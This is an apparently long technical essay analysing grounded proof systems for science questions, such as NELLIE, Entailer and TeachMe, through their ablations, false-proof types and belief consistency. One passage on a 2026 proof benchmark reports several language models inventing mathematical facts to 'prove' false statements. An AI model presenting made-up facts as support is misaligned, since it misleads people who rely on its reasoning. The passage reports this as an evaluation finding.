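The fact NELLIE retrieves is true even when the hypothesis is false. For the wrong option about dust storms in the forest-fire question, NELLIE could retrieve the fact that forest fires increase soil erosion. The generator would then have to write a premise like "soil erosion can cause violent dust storms". If that premise passed as a loose match for the corpus fact that soil erosion is when wind and moving water move soil from fields, the proof would rest on two true facts and a bad match.

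Retrieval would do less harm if the step checker reliably rejected such matches and strained decompositions. Weir and colleagues considered the entailment filters the weak point, and later evidence supports them. In *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic* (Weir, Sanders and colleagues, 2024), NELLIE's classifier filter scored 37 at judging decompositions for science questions, while the same type of classifier scored 66 after training on more carefully labelled examples. When the filter is weak, the mix of premises the generator proposes strongly influences which proofs NELLIE accepts.

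### Why templates lowered recall

The effect of templates is harder to explain, because they should give NELLIE more ways to prove a hypothesis. If NELLIE had unlimited time and kept all its other candidates, adding template candidates could not make a provable option unprovable. Apart from luck in the sampling, templates could reduce the number of proofs only by taking something else away, most likely search time.

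In 2022, NELLIE was set to generate 500 candidates from templates, 10 for each of 50 patterns, and 100 by free sampling. If it made one call to the generator for each source of candidates and each call took two seconds, it could decompose 15 sentences in 90 seconds with three sources, and 22 without templates. The real difference was probably larger, since writing 500 candidates takes longer than writing 100. Templates may therefore have lowered recall simply by using up the time limit.

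Weir and colleagues raise another possibility, which is that the additional proofs found without templates were mostly bad proofs of right answers. We can test this roughly by treating the share of wrong options proved as a measure of how often NELLIE finds a bad proof of anything. If it proves a share *g* of right answers soundly, and finds bad proofs for the remainder as often as it does for wrong options, then

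*r* = *g* + (1 − *g*) × *f*, and so *g* = (*r* − *f*) / (1 − *f*)

| Version of NELLIE | Right answers proved | Estimated share proved soundly |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.1% | 38.1% |
| Without template conditioning | 57.4% | 36.9% |
| Without retrieval conditioning | 35.3% | 28.5% |

By this estimate, templates didn't reduce the number of sound proofs, and the apparent loss of recall consists of bad proofs that happened to support right answers. Retrieval still adds about 10 points, instead of 17. The assumption behind the estimate is crude, because a bad proof may be easier to find for a true statement than for a false one, since the corpus contains more sentences that nearly support the true statement. If so, even fewer proofs are sound, and the version without templates might lose the most, because it accepts bad proofs most readily.

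The two explanations are compatible. Templates may have used up time that NELLIE would otherwise have spent on deeper and looser searches, which mostly produced bad proofs.

This possibility also makes the precision gain less impressive. Without retrieval, NELLIE accepted 217 proofs, of which 55% were of right answers. The full system accepted 189 more, and 30% of this net addition was of right answers. Removing templates added a net 119 more, of which only 15% were of right answers. We would expect the same pattern from a single system that found its best proofs first and added worse ones as it searched longer or relaxed its standards.

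The ablation therefore doesn't establish that templates lead to better premises. A stricter filter might have improved precision just as much without templates. One could test this by raising the filter threshold of the version without templates from the standard 70% until its recall fell to 52.1%, then comparing its precision with the full system's 43.5%. Giving both versions the same number of decompositions, instead of the same number of seconds, would show how much of the effect came from the time limit.

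### When a grounded proof certainly exists

Another experiment gives some evidence that templates do steer the search usefully. Weir and colleagues replaced the hypotheses from NELLIE's rewriting model with "gold" hypotheses that people wrote for EntailmentBank, which removed rewriting errors like the one about the embryo. For the fully groundable hypotheses, recall was 75.6% with templates and 73.1% without.

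In the gold test, templates raised recall instead of lowering it, even though they still took up search time. Templates copy sentence patterns from the corpus, and they are most useful when the corpus contains the sentence that the proof needs. When it doesn't, the generator writes premises that match the corpus's style but state facts the corpus lacks. The result is consistent with the idea that much of the recall lost in the main test came from questions with no sound grounded proof.

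But the evidence is weak. With 109 hypotheses, the difference is about three proofs, which could easily be luck. The gold test also differs from the main one in both the wording of the hypotheses and the coverage of the corpus, so it's unclear which reversed the effect. And it measures only recall, not whether the additional proofs were sound.

The gold test is more informative about missing proofs. Its hypotheses were all true and well worded, and the corpus had the facts to prove them, yet the full system failed to prove about a quarter. Those failures must therefore have come from the search or the filters.

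On the WorldTree questions, removing templates slightly raised accuracy. This test has almost five times as many questions as the EntailmentBank test, so chance affects its results less. EntailmentBank may also favour templates, because its training trees determined which 50 patterns NELLIE used. The 2022 results therefore support the claim that templates made NELLIE's proofs more precise on EntailmentBank, but not that they generally helped it choose the right answer.

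### Which version to use when silence is allowed

Accuracy treats a wrong answer and no answer as equally bad. For a system that can abstain, the share of its answers that are right may matter more. Among the EntailmentBank questions that each version answered, accuracy was about:

- 66% for the full system
- 55% without templates
- 73% without retrieval

The version with the lowest recall was therefore the most reliable when it answered, but it answered fewer than half of the questions, compared with about two-thirds for the full system.

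Whether NELLIE does better with or without retrieval depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. Out of 100 questions, the full system would get about 44 right and 23 wrong. Without retrieval, it would get at most 35 right and about 13 wrong. If wrong answers carry no penalty, the full system is better. If each right answer adds one point and each wrong answer subtracts two, the full system scores about −1, while the version without retrieval scores 7 to 9, depending on how many of its true proofs were outscored. The two versions score the same when a wrong answer subtracts roughly as much as a right one adds. Even without retrieval, more than a quarter of NELLIE's answers are wrong, which is too many for most uses where abstaining matters.

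Removing retrieval is also a blunt way to make NELLIE more cautious. There are signs that keeping it and ignoring low-scoring proofs would work instead. The full system answered about 225 questions, and for 177 of them it had a proof of the right answer. The other 48 had proofs only of wrong options. With at most three false proofs each, those 48 questions can account for no more than 144 of the 229 false proofs, so at least 85 were for questions where NELLIE had also proved the right answer. Yet a false proof outscored the right answer's proof in only 28 questions. The scores therefore seem to contain useful information that a count of accepted proofs leaves out.

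These figures also suggest that false proofs cluster on certain questions. If each wrong option had an independent 23% chance of a proof, 54% of the 162 questions with no proof of the right answer would have had at least one false proof. The actual share was about 30%. NELLIE tended to prove several options for some questions and none for others, perhaps because the corpus covers some topics far better than others. If so, a proof is weaker evidence that an answer is right when the corpus has many facts on the topic, and a missing proof is weaker evidence that an answer is wrong when the corpus has few.

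The balance changes again if NELLIE audits another model's answers instead of choosing its own. Take the earlier example of a model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and suppose that each version of NELLIE accepts right and wrong answers at the rates derived above:

| Version of NELLIE | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Precision of the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
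| Full system | 42 | 4.5 | 90% |
| Without template conditioning | 46 | 6.5 | 88% |
| Without retrieval conditioning | 28 | 1.9 | 94% |

Retrieval now lowers precision by only about 4 points, compared with 12 when NELLIE considers every option. It still lets the audit confirm many more right answers, but it also more than doubles the number of wrong answers the audit confirms. As in the earlier example, the real number of wrong answers confirmed would probably be higher, because a capable model's mistakes tend to be plausible.

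Failure to find a proof would reveal little about whether an answer is wrong. With the full system, 29% of the answers without a proof would be wrong, only slightly more than the 20% of all answers that were wrong. Removing retrieval lowers the 29% to 26%, because so many right answers then go unproved. NELLIE's 2022 proofs were thus better at confirming right answers than at identifying wrong ones.

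### Newer models

No published work appears to have repeated this measurement with newer language models. The 2024 version of the NELLIE paper has its own ablation, but it reports accuracy and some recall figures, not precision. So it is unknown whether retrieval still more than doubles the number of false proofs when the generator and checker are much stronger.

A stronger generator might write fewer false premises, or it might write more convincing ones when the hypothesis is wrong. NELLIE's generator was trained only to write premises for whatever conclusion it was given, so it can't reject a false one. A general-purpose model can respond that a claim is false, but it doesn't always do so. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of university-level mathematical proofs, includes problems that ask for a proof of a false statement. One concerns minimum spanning trees, which are the sets of links that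 connect every point in a network with the lowest total weight. Several models invented properties of graphs to complete the proof. The human expert gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a score of zero, noting that it relied on "made up facts" or had missed some cases. GPT-5 Pro correctly identified the statement as false, but then "proved" a different false statement and scored 0.25.

In an algebra problem from the same benchmark, OpenAI's o3-deep-research supported a false statement with the incorrect claim that the polynomials in two variables, *x* and *y*, form a principal ideal domain. This would mean that every ideal, a certain kind of subset, consists of the multiples of a single element. The polynomials with no constant term form an ideal that is a counterexample, because it contains both *x* and *y*, and only constants divide both.

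These models date from 2025, and their proofs were not grounded in a corpus. A grounded search would have had to find support for the claim about polynomials, and an algebra corpus shouldn't contain any. But retrieval conditioning could have supplied a similar statement that is true, such as the theorem that polynomials in one variable over a field form a principal ideal domain. The checker would then have to detect that the theorem doesn't extend to two variables.

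## The 2024 version of NELLIE and the errors its proofs exposed

In the 2024 version of the paper, NELLIE answered 71.4% of the EntailmentBank questions correctly, up from 43.8% in 2022. It also scored 71.4% on the WorldTree questions. The method was the same, but Weir and colleagues had switched to the 3-billion-parameter generator and a better question converter, added the self-ask filter, and doubled the search time.

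Going back to the old converter lowered accuracy by more than 10 points, and using a smaller generator lowered it by more than 5. If these effects add up, the new converter and larger generator explain over half of the rise. The rest may come from the filter and the longer search, whose effects the researchers don't report separately. Much of NELLIE's improvement therefore came from better-worded hypotheses and better premises rather than new ways of steering the search.

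### Accuracy against an ungrounded prover

The main comparison is with Entailer, a 2022 system that also builds proof trees by backward chaining. Entailer stops at a premise when its own language model rates the premise as very likely to be true, so its proofs don't have to end in facts from a corpus. Weir and colleagues reimplemented Entailer's search and tested two model sizes, each with trees of up to three levels and with trees of exactly one level.

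| System | Grounded in a corpus | EntailmentBank accuracy | WorldTree accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NELLIE (3B generator) | yes | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Entailer-3B, up to three levels | no | 48.7% | 45.2% |
| Entailer-3B, one level | no | 64.9% | 47.7% |
| Entailer-11B, up to three levels | no | 73.2% | 73.2% |
| Entailer-11B, one level | no | 71.1% | 74.1% |

NELLIE beat the three-level Entailer-3B by 23 points on EntailmentBank and 26 on WorldTree. The EntailmentBank lead is partly due to the three-level setting, since Entailer-3B scored 16 points higher there with only one level, which cuts the lead to 6.5 points. The larger Entailer did no worse on EntailmentBank with more levels. A plausible explanation is that each extra level gives a weak model more chances to accept a false premise or reject a true one, whereas a corpus lookup doesn't depend on what the generator's model has memorised.

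The "3B" label also flatters NELLIE a little, since it leaves out the 11-billion-parameter model that wrote the hypotheses.

NELLIE scored 1.8 points lower than Entailer-11B on both tests. On EntailmentBank, which has 339 questions, that is a difference of about six questions and could easily be chance. The exam questions come in an easy set and a harder "Challenge" set, and most of the gap was in the harder set. On EntailmentBank, NELLIE trailed by 0.9 points on the easy questions (76.4% to 77.3%) and by 3.8 on the Challenge questions (60.4% to 64.2%). The split on WorldTree was almost the same. Harder questions may need facts that the corpus lacks but a large model has learned.

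Grounding therefore lowered NELLIE's accuracy only slightly. NELLIE also reached this accuracy with logically structured explanations. The best earlier system with grounded explanations, *Diff*-Explainer, scored 71.5% on WorldTree, but its explanations are sets of linked facts that don't show which facts imply which.

### The ablation without precision

Weir and colleagues repeated the ablation with the new system. Removing retrieval conditioning lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points, and removing template conditioning lowered it by 1 to 1.5. The loss from removing templates was similar whether or not retrieval was present, so the two methods seem to help independently.

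This ablation is better controlled than the 2022 one in one respect, because the researchers replaced the steered candidates with freely sampled ones instead of dropping them. If the total stayed near 120 candidates per step, the version without templates no longer had a much lighter workload, so time saved is a less likely explanation for the difference between the versions.

The benefit of templates is still small. On EntailmentBank, 1 to 1.5 points is three to five questions, and the researchers describe the version without templates as performing "similarly" well. They ran most of their development experiments three times with different random seeds, saw little variation, and then switched to single runs. This suggests that randomness in the sampling matters little, but a different set of 339 exam questions could still change a result by several points.

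Retrieval also matters less than it did in 2022, when it added at least 8.5 points of accuracy on EntailmentBank. This may be because the stronger generator more often writes premises that the corpus supports, even without starting from a retrieved fact. The step checkers now matter at least as much as the guidance, since using weaker ones lowered accuracy by 3–7%.

Without figures for proof precision, the 2024 ablation leaves open how many false proofs each method adds. Consider two imaginary systems that both answer 71.4% of four-option questions correctly:

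| | Cautious system | Lenient system |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers proved | 72% | 90% |
| Wrong options proved | 5% | 45% |
| Questions where a false proof outscores the right one | 0.6% | 18.6% |
| Accuracy | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Proof precision | 83% | 40% |

The two systems do equally well on the exam, but the lenient one would be nearly useless for checking someone else's answers because it would accept almost half of the wrong ones. NELLIE could fall anywhere between them or outside that range.

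Changing the checker's threshold, which the researchers tuned for accuracy, would move NELLIE between these positions. The paper gives two values for the threshold, 50% in the main text and 70% in an appendix. Reporting precision and recall at both values would have shown how much one falls as the other rises.

### Adding facts instead of guidance

One experiment does give some indirect evidence about false proofs. It uses OpenBookQA, a set of science questions that each combine a WorldTree fact with a piece of common knowledge from a separate pool. One pair of facts is that metals conduct electricity and that a suit of armor is made of metal. With both in the corpus, a proof takes a single step:

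```
A suit of armor conducts electricity.
├── A suit of armor is made of metal. [common knowledge]
└── Metals conduct electricity. [WorldTree]
```

Without the fact about armor, NELLIE would need other support for that premise, which a corpus of school science may not contain. Weir and colleagues therefore ran NELLIE on these questions with and without the common-knowledge pool. They didn't retrain it, and they switched off template conditioning because the added facts follow no fixed sentence patterns. They were testing an old ambition for expert systems, that a system should be "improvable merely by making statements to it", as the computer scientist John McCarthy wrote in 1959.

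The added facts raised accuracy by 11 to 12 points and proof recall by 9 to 12. Retrieval conditioning, tested on the same questions, raised accuracy by 5 points and recall by 13.

Accuracy equals recall minus the outscored rate. With the added facts, accuracy rose about as much as recall, so the outscored rate barely changed. With retrieval, recall rose by 13 points but accuracy by only 5, so the outscored rate must have risen by about 8 points.

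Some of the 8 points may come not from new false proofs but from questions where a wrong option already had a high-scoring proof and retrieval only added a weaker proof of the right answer. NELLIE gets such questions wrong with or without retrieval. Still, the result fits the 2022 finding that retrieval adds many proofs that don't help separate right answers from wrong ones.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to retrieval, because each OpenBookQA question comes with one common-knowledge fact. The pool therefore contains many facts chosen to help explain right answers and few chosen to make a wrong option look good. Adding an encyclopedia would supply useful facts, but also many more sentences that a wrong option could loosely match. The experiment shows that missing facts limited NELLIE's performance on these questions, but it is unclear how much NELLIE would gain from facts that nobody had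 selected.

### Three kinds of false proof

A wrong answer from an ordinary classifier gives a developer little to work with. NELLIE's false proofs can be read, and Weir and colleagues used them to identify recurring faults. One is the property inheritance error, in which a proof gives a thing a property that only some members of its class have. The penguin proof is the simplest example, and this one is from NELLIE:

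```
Planting a tree will have a negative effect on an ecosystem.
├── Planting trees is a human activity.
└── Human activity can have a negative effect on an ecosystem.
```

Both premises are true, but "can" means only that some human activities harm ecosystems, and the premises don't establish that planting trees is one of them. If the corpus also contained the fact that human activity can have a positive effect on an ecosystem, the same pattern would prove the opposite conclusion.

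Another proof that the researchers put in this category has a different error. Its premises are that solids are made of matter and that sound travels only through matter, and its conclusion is that sound can only travel through solids. Air and water are also made of matter, so the premises don't rule out sound traveling through them.

A checker can't reject these steps by their form alone, because the sound step about the mirror and reflective objects has the same form as the penguin proof. Telling them apart requires knowledge of exceptions, which corpus sentences rarely mention. "Birds can fly", for example, leaves out the word "most". Banning the form would also remove many good proofs along with the bad ones, because "X is a kind of Y" is one of the three most frequent templates in EntailmentBank's trees.

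In semantic drift, a word or a role changes meaning between one sentence and the next, as in this proof (lightly reworded):

```
Cutting wood with a saw takes light.
├── People cut wood with saws.
└── A saw requires light.
    └── Seeing requires light. [fact]
```

The upper step is reasonable, since if a saw required light, cutting wood with one would too. The error is in the match below it, because people need light to see what they are cutting, but the saw itself doesn't. The entailment model may also have mistaken the noun "saw" for the past tense of "see", but the proof alone doesn't show whether it did.

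Drift can produce a false proof without any decomposition. In another example, NELLIE proves the claim that temperature decreases when heat is applied directly from the fact that something's temperature decreases as heat is transferred *from* it. The wording is nearly the same, but the fact describes an object losing heat rather than receiving it. The search stops as soon as it finds a matching fact, so more time or a better generator wouldn't prevent an error like this.

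The remaining fault occurs before the search begins, when the converter writes a hypothesis that doesn't mean what the option means. The 2022 converter did this with the embryo's chromosomes, and the 2024 one did it with the ethanol option "decreased cost of fuel production". The root of this tree is the hypothesis it wrote, and the two premises are invented to show what could follow:

```
Using ethanol has an unfavorable effect on the cost of fuel.
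├── Ethanol costs more to produce than gasoline.
└── A fuel that costs more to produce makes fuel more expensive.
```

If the corpus contained both premises, NELLIE would have a decent argument that ethanol makes fuel more expensive, but would count it in favour of an option about costs going *down*. A stricter step checker wouldn't catch this, because the error isn't in the steps. NELLIE's filters take the question's background sentences as input but not its last sentence, which here contains the request for an unfavourable effect.

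Each fault requires a different check. A reader can catch the one in the tree-planting proof by reading the step and thinking of exceptions. For the saw, the reader has to compare the generated premise with the corpus fact beneath it. For ethanol, the whole proof tree may look fine, and the reader can find the error only by comparing the root with the original option.

### Missing proofs, and right answers with faulty ones

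Weir and colleagues sorted 136 of NELLIE's wrong answers on EntailmentBank by cause. The most common cause, as in 2022, was that NELLIE found no proof of the right option, rather than any of the faults above. The final system's accuracy of 71.4% on the 339 test questions leaves only about 97 errors, so some of the 136 must come from a weaker version or from other questions. The proportions may therefore not describe the final system exactly.

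Readable proofs are less helpful for diagnosing this kind of failure. A developer can see from the proof why NELLIE accepted a false claim about saws. But when NELLIE finds no proof, the developer would have to go through the rejected candidates to find out why, and a single search can produce thousands of them.

Fixing the false proofs would also improve accuracy less than one might expect from their number. If NELLIE's only proof for a question is false and a better checker removes it, NELLIE gives no answer and still scores zero, even though no answer is usually better than a confident mistake.

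Right answers can also have bad proofs. The researchers inspected 50 trees that NELLIE had produced for questions it got right, and found 39 of them, or 78%, fully acceptable. Most of the other 11 had one incomplete step, whose premises left out something the conclusion needed. With a sample this small, the true share of acceptable trees could plausibly be from about 65% to 87%.

If the sample is representative, NELLIE gave a right answer with an acceptable proof on about 56% of questions (71.4% × 78%), and a right answer with a flawed proof on about 16%. The 78% is close to the earlier rough estimate for the 2022 system, which implied that about 73% of its proofs of right answers were sound. This agreement is only suggestive, because the system had changed and the inspection covered only winning proofs.

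An incomplete step is a milder fault than a false one. Often the missing premise is true and obvious, and a person would fill it in without noticing. One of the proofs that Weir and colleagues print as a good example shows how this can happen (the wording here is simplified):

```
The particles in a block of iron speed up as it melts.
├── An iron block is an object.
│   ├── Any block of a material is an object.
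│   │   └── Blocks are objects. [fact]
│   └── Iron is a thing.
│       └── Iron is a metal. [fact]
└── When an object melts, its particles speed up.
    ├── Melting turns a solid into a liquid by adding heat.
    │   └── [fact in nearly the same words]
    └── When an object gains heat, its particles speed up.
        └── When a substance's temperature rises, its
            molecules speed up. [fact]
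```

The last match assumes that adding heat raises the temperature, which is usually true but not during melting. Iron at its melting point absorbs heat without getting hotter until all of it is liquid. So the fact about temperature doesn't support the claim about what happens while the iron is melting, even though the conclusion is the exam's correct answer. Most readers would probably accept the tree, but a physics teacher might not, which shows how much a figure like 39 out of 50 depends on who is judging.

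Leaving a premise unstated does more harm when the answer is wrong. A checker that accepts proofs of right answers with a true premise missing will also accept proofs of wrong answers with a false premise missing, because it checks only the sentences that are written. In the tree-planting proof, the missing premise is that planting trees is one of the harmful human activities. If the generator had been required to state it, the self-ask filter could have rejected it as false.

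Requiring complete steps would therefore remove some false proofs, but also the flawed proofs of right answers. If NELLIE found no better proofs to replace them, its accuracy could fall from 71% to about 56%. The loss would be smaller if a stricter checker also led the search to sounder proofs. Follow-up work by Weir and colleagues offers some support for this, since a better-trained entailment classifier improved both accuracy and proof quality.

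## How Entailer builds proofs from what the model itself believes

NELLIE can't soundly prove a right answer if its corpus lacks a fact that the proof needs. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022) avoided this problem in *Entailer* by using no corpus, and the larger version of their system slightly outscored NELLIE. The system stops its search at any premise that its own language model rates as true with enough confidence. The researchers call such premises the model's beliefs. By their definition, a model believes a statement if it answers "yes" when asked whether the statement is true. This definition assumes nothing about the model's inner workings.

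### One model, three tasks

Entailer uses one T5 model with 11 billion parameters, which Tafjord and colleagues trained to do three things. The examples are theirs:

| Task | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Propose premises | A paperclip is made of metal. | A paperclip is made of steel. Steel is a metal. |
| Score a statement's truth | A paperclip is made of steel. | 0.995 |
| Score a step's validity | The conclusion and both premises | 0.998 |

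EntailmentBank provided training examples of good steps but no bad ones, so the researchers had an early version of Entailer write proofs for wrong exam answers. In one, a rabbit has six legs because a rabbit is an animal and animals have six legs. Crowdworkers judged whether each premise was true, then whether the conclusion would follow if the premises were true. Examples like the rabbit proof, which has a false premise but a valid step, let the model learn to score truth and validity separately. The crowdworkers' labels added about 7,000 premises and 3,400 steps to the training data.

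### When a proof replaces a direct score

In its most thorough setting, Entailer samples six sets of premises for a hypothesis. It discards any set in which a premise or the step scores below 0.5, and keeps the set with the highest proof score:

proof score = product of the premises' scores × validity score of the step

Entailer then tries to prove each premise in the same way. Each premise has a direct score, the model's immediate rating of its truth, and may also have a proof score. Entailer uses whichever is higher. If the direct score is higher, it drops the proof and the premise becomes a leaf.

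This tree is one of Entailer's own, lightly reworded, but the scores below are invented:

```
A magnet will stick to a belt buckle.
├── Belt buckles are sometimes magnetic.
│   ├── Some metals are magnetic.
│   └── Belt buckles are made of metal.
└── Magnets stick to magnetic metals.
```

1. The two upper premises have direct scores of 0.80 and 0.98, and the step scores 0.95. The proof score is 0.80 × 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.74.
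2. Entailer tries to prove the weaker premise, that a belt buckle is sometimes magnetic. The two premises beneath it score 0.97 and 0.98, and the step scores 0.96, which gives 0.91. This replaces the direct score of 0.80.
3. The score of the whole proof rises to 0.91 × 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.85.
4. For the premise about magnetic metals, the best step Entailer finds has a validity of 0.97. Multiplying by 0.97 can't give a result above 0.98, so the premise stays a leaf.

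NELLIE's weakest-step rule would give the finished tree 0.95, so Entailer penalises long proofs more.

For the hypothesis itself, however, the proof score always overrides the direct score. If the model directly rated "a magnet will stick to a wooden table" at 0.90 but its best proof scored only 0.30, Entailer would still choose the belt buckle. That answer is right, but its proof is loose, because the fact that some metals are magnetic doesn't show that the metal in belt buckles is, and many buckles are brass.

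### Accuracy and human ratings

Tafjord and colleagues tested Entailer on 500 questions from OpenBookQA and 557 from QuaRTz, a set of questions about how one quantity affects another. They compared the proofs with direct answers, where the same model picks the option it rates most likely to be true.

| Method | OpenBookQA | QuaRTz |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 75.2% | 74.1% |
| Proofs of up to three levels | 75.2% | 75.4% |

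Answering by proof therefore did not reduce accuracy, but it took about six minutes a question. Single-level proofs were about as accurate and took 80 seconds.

Direct and proof-based answers scored equally on OpenBookQA but differed on many questions. On 51 questions, only the direct answer was right. If that count comes from the version in the table, there must also have been about 51 questions where only the proof-based answer was right. Picking the right answer whenever either one was right would then give an accuracy of about 85%. But when the researchers picked the more confident answer, accuracy hardly improved, so the confidence scores were a poor guide to which answer to trust.

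Six people from the researchers' institute compared Entailer's one-step proofs with explanations from Macaw, an earlier question-answering system that writes explanations as free text. They rated 100 pairs without knowing that the explanations came from different systems. They judged that the conclusion clearly followed from the premises in over 70% of Entailer's proofs and 34% of Macaw's explanations. They also rated about 90% of Entailer's premises as correct and were unsure about nearly all the others. Overall, they preferred Entailer's proof in 57% of pairs and Macaw's explanation in 23%.

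The ratings covered only 100 questions that Entailer had answered correctly, so they don't show how convincing its proofs of wrong answers are. Even for right answers, up to 30% of the proofs had conclusions that the raters didn't think clearly followed, although Entailer's model had accepted every step. Some of that gap may be due to the raters, since people often disagree about whether a step is valid.

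### Coherent but false

Tafjord and colleagues call Entailer's proofs "faithful" because the proof determines the answer, and "truthful" because the model rates every premise as true. A proof can be "truthful" in this sense and still have a false premise. One of Entailer's proofs starts from the premises that deserts have little water and that plants are forced closer together as water decreases, and concludes that desert plants grow closer together. The step is valid, but the second premise is false.

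False beliefs caused a third of the 51 errors described above, while bad reasoning caused 47% and flawed questions 20%. The share due to false beliefs is probably higher among Entailer's other errors, because the model could answer all 51 of these questions correctly without a proof.

The most common kind of bad reasoning, found in 20% of the 51 cases, was a premise that nearly repeated the hypothesis. Entailer is especially prone to this because it can accept the repeated claim as a leaf if the model rates it as true. The proof then does little more than restate the direct answer. NELLIE can also generate such a premise, but it would still have to find support for it in the corpus.

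An Entailer proof can show that an answer fits with other statements the model rates as true, but not that those statements are true. The same network proposes the premises, rates their truth and checks the steps, so its mistakes across these tasks are unlikely to be independent. For example, it may propose the false premise "copper is magnetic" and then rate it as true.

Making a model's beliefs more consistent doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models with Rationality*, used Entailer's model to build a network of over 350 related statements for each question. A solver then removed contradictions by changing the true-or-false labels the model was least confident in, or by dropping weak rules. The researchers measured consistency as how often the model believed a step's conclusion when it believed the premises. On EntailmentBank,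 consistency rose from 87.0% to 96.1%, but accuracy only rose from 79.4% to 79.9%. On two other datasets, consistency rose by 8 and 11 points, while accuracy changed by a point or less.

In one case, the solver made the model's beliefs consistent by changing a correct one. Asked which type of water reservoir could always provide fresh water, the model had rejected river deltas. But it was confident that a river delta is a kind of reservoir and that a reservoir could always provide fresh water. The solver resolved the conflict by accepting river deltas.

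### Correcting a belief

Tafjord and colleagues argue that Entailer's proofs are useful even when the answer is wrong. Unless the question is flawed, a wrong answer must come from a false premise or an invalid step, which the user can see in the proof. In their hypothetical example, Entailer concludes that a magnet can attract a penny because pennies are made of copper and copper is magnetic. The user replies that copper isn't magnetic. With this correction added to its input, Entailer reaches the opposite answer.

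*Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022) describes TeachMe, a system that stores the user's corrections without changing the model itself. For each new question, TeachMe retrieves up to five corrections and shows them to the model. It also forces the model to start a proof with each one, which is the same technique as NELLIE's retrieval conditioning.

In the first test, a program simulated the user. Whenever TeachMe got a training question wrong, the program added the main science fact from a human-written proof to TeachMe's memory. Accuracy on new questions rose from 72.6% to 77.0% on OpenBookQA and from 73.6% to 75.9% on QuaRTz. This shows that relevant facts help, but not that a user can find a false belief, since the program never used TeachMe's proofs.

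On OpenBookQA, the corrections changed 74 answers from wrong to right, but the net gain was only 22, so they must also have changed about 52 from right to wrong. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues examined 50 of the 74 improvements and found that about a quarter rested on an irrelevant fact and an incoherent proof. As in NELLIE, forcing a proof to use a retrieved fact can produce a false proof as well as a true one.

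The second test had eight real users, all from the researchers' organisation. Each spent an average of 19 minutes teaching TeachMe, using five questions it had got wrong. Its accuracy on 26 related questions then rose from 38% to 55%. Across all users, 41 answers changed from wrong to right and 7 from right to wrong. One of the 7 answered a question about which animal uses gills to breathe in water. TeachMe retrieved a user's fact about animals navigating by magnetic patterns and changed its answer from salmon to penguins.

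Only 12% of the users' actions marked a premise as false, while about 61% supplied a new or missing fact. Teaching therefore worked mainly by filling gaps in what the model could use. The design assumes that users already know the right answer and therefore when to look for a mistake. Someone relying on the system for an answer would have to notice the false premise unprompted.

Users can be wrong too. In an example from the TeachMe paper, the user teaches the system that a penny is made of copper, and the system concludes that a magnet can't attract one. But British pennies made since 1992 are mostly copper-plated steel, which magnets attract.

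### Beliefs as premises in later work

Entailer's definition of belief works best if a model gives consistent answers about a statement. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, tested this consistency by asking models both to verify and to refute the same claim. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both verified and refuted about 30% of claims, and did neither for another 10% to 20%.

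A prover could reject any premise that doesn't get a clear verdict. On the claims that did get one, the models' F1 score, averaged over true and false claims, was about 0.06 higher (on a scale from 0 to 1) than when they judged every claim true or false. But only about 54% of claims got a clear verdict, so a prover with this rule would lose many usable premises. Some of the gain may also come from skipping harder claims.

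Newer models may be more consistent. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) found that describing highly capable models as having beliefs is useful, and that inferred beliefs generally better predict the outputs of more capable models. This makes it more meaningful to say that a proof reflects a model's beliefs, but a model can consistently hold a false belief.

Another approach keeps the model's beliefs as premises but uses formal logic for the steps. *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (Cotnareanu, Chetelat and colleagues, 2026) presents ARGOS, in which a language model supplies commonsense premises that a problem leaves unstated. The same model scores each premise for plausibility and relevance, and a logic solver works out what follows. On puzzles about family relationships, Llama 3 70B reached 78% accuracy with ARGOS, compared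 with 69% for a majority vote over 20 written chains of reasoning. ARGOS corrected 112 wrong answers but changed 35 correct answers to wrong ones.

The added premises never changed the logical answer to any of these puzzles, so the 35 new errors probably came from ARGOS's fallback, a vote by the language model when the solver can't decide. Family relationships follow strict rules, though, so a model is less likely to supply a false premise about them than about, say, desert plants.

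For some questions, people can reasonably hold beliefs that prove opposite answers. *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense* (Cotnareanu, Roverato and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of whether to bring a gift to a birthday party when nobody has mentioned gifts. Its system, PACS, samples many sets of beliefs, uses a solver to reach a conclusion from each, and takes a majority vote. PACS was more accurate than earlier methods on several benchmarks. But it aims to find what most people would conclude, so a widely shared misconception would count as a correct premise.

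Checking a model's beliefs before using them in proofs would be a more direct way to find out whether they are true. In *From Models to Microtheories*, Weir, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write the facts it would use to answer a set of training questions, then removed duplicates and selected the most useful facts. When a prover could use these facts as well as Wikipedia, it fully grounded up to 8% more answers, and the accuracy of grounded answers rose by up to 8 points. For school science, GPT-4 wrote about 20,000 statements, but 800 were enough to prove the answers to all 744 training questions that the prover could ground. An expert could check those 800 statements once, whereas Entailer may produce new premises for every question.

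## How TreeWise applied a stricter test to each proof step

A prover can combine true facts into a false proof, even if an expert has checked every fact in its corpus. NELLIE did this when it proved that planting a tree harms an ecosystem. Language models can write plausible premises for almost any claim, right or wrong, so the step checker largely determines which claims get a proof. If the checker accepts bad steps, a better corpus or generator won't prevent false proofs.

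In 2024, Weir and colleagues set out to build a better checker for TreeWise, the successor to NELLIE. They blamed the weakness of earlier checkers partly on the training data, because the people who labelled it didn't agree on what a valid step is. Annotators had been asked little more than whether the reasoning went wrong, so each had to decide how much a step could leave unstated. Two annotators gave the same label 70% of the time on the data collected for Entailer, and only 61% of the time on a larger collection of steps written by GPT-3. Most of the labels in both collections were positive, but Weir and colleagues found many redundant, irrelevant and fallacious arguments in the data.

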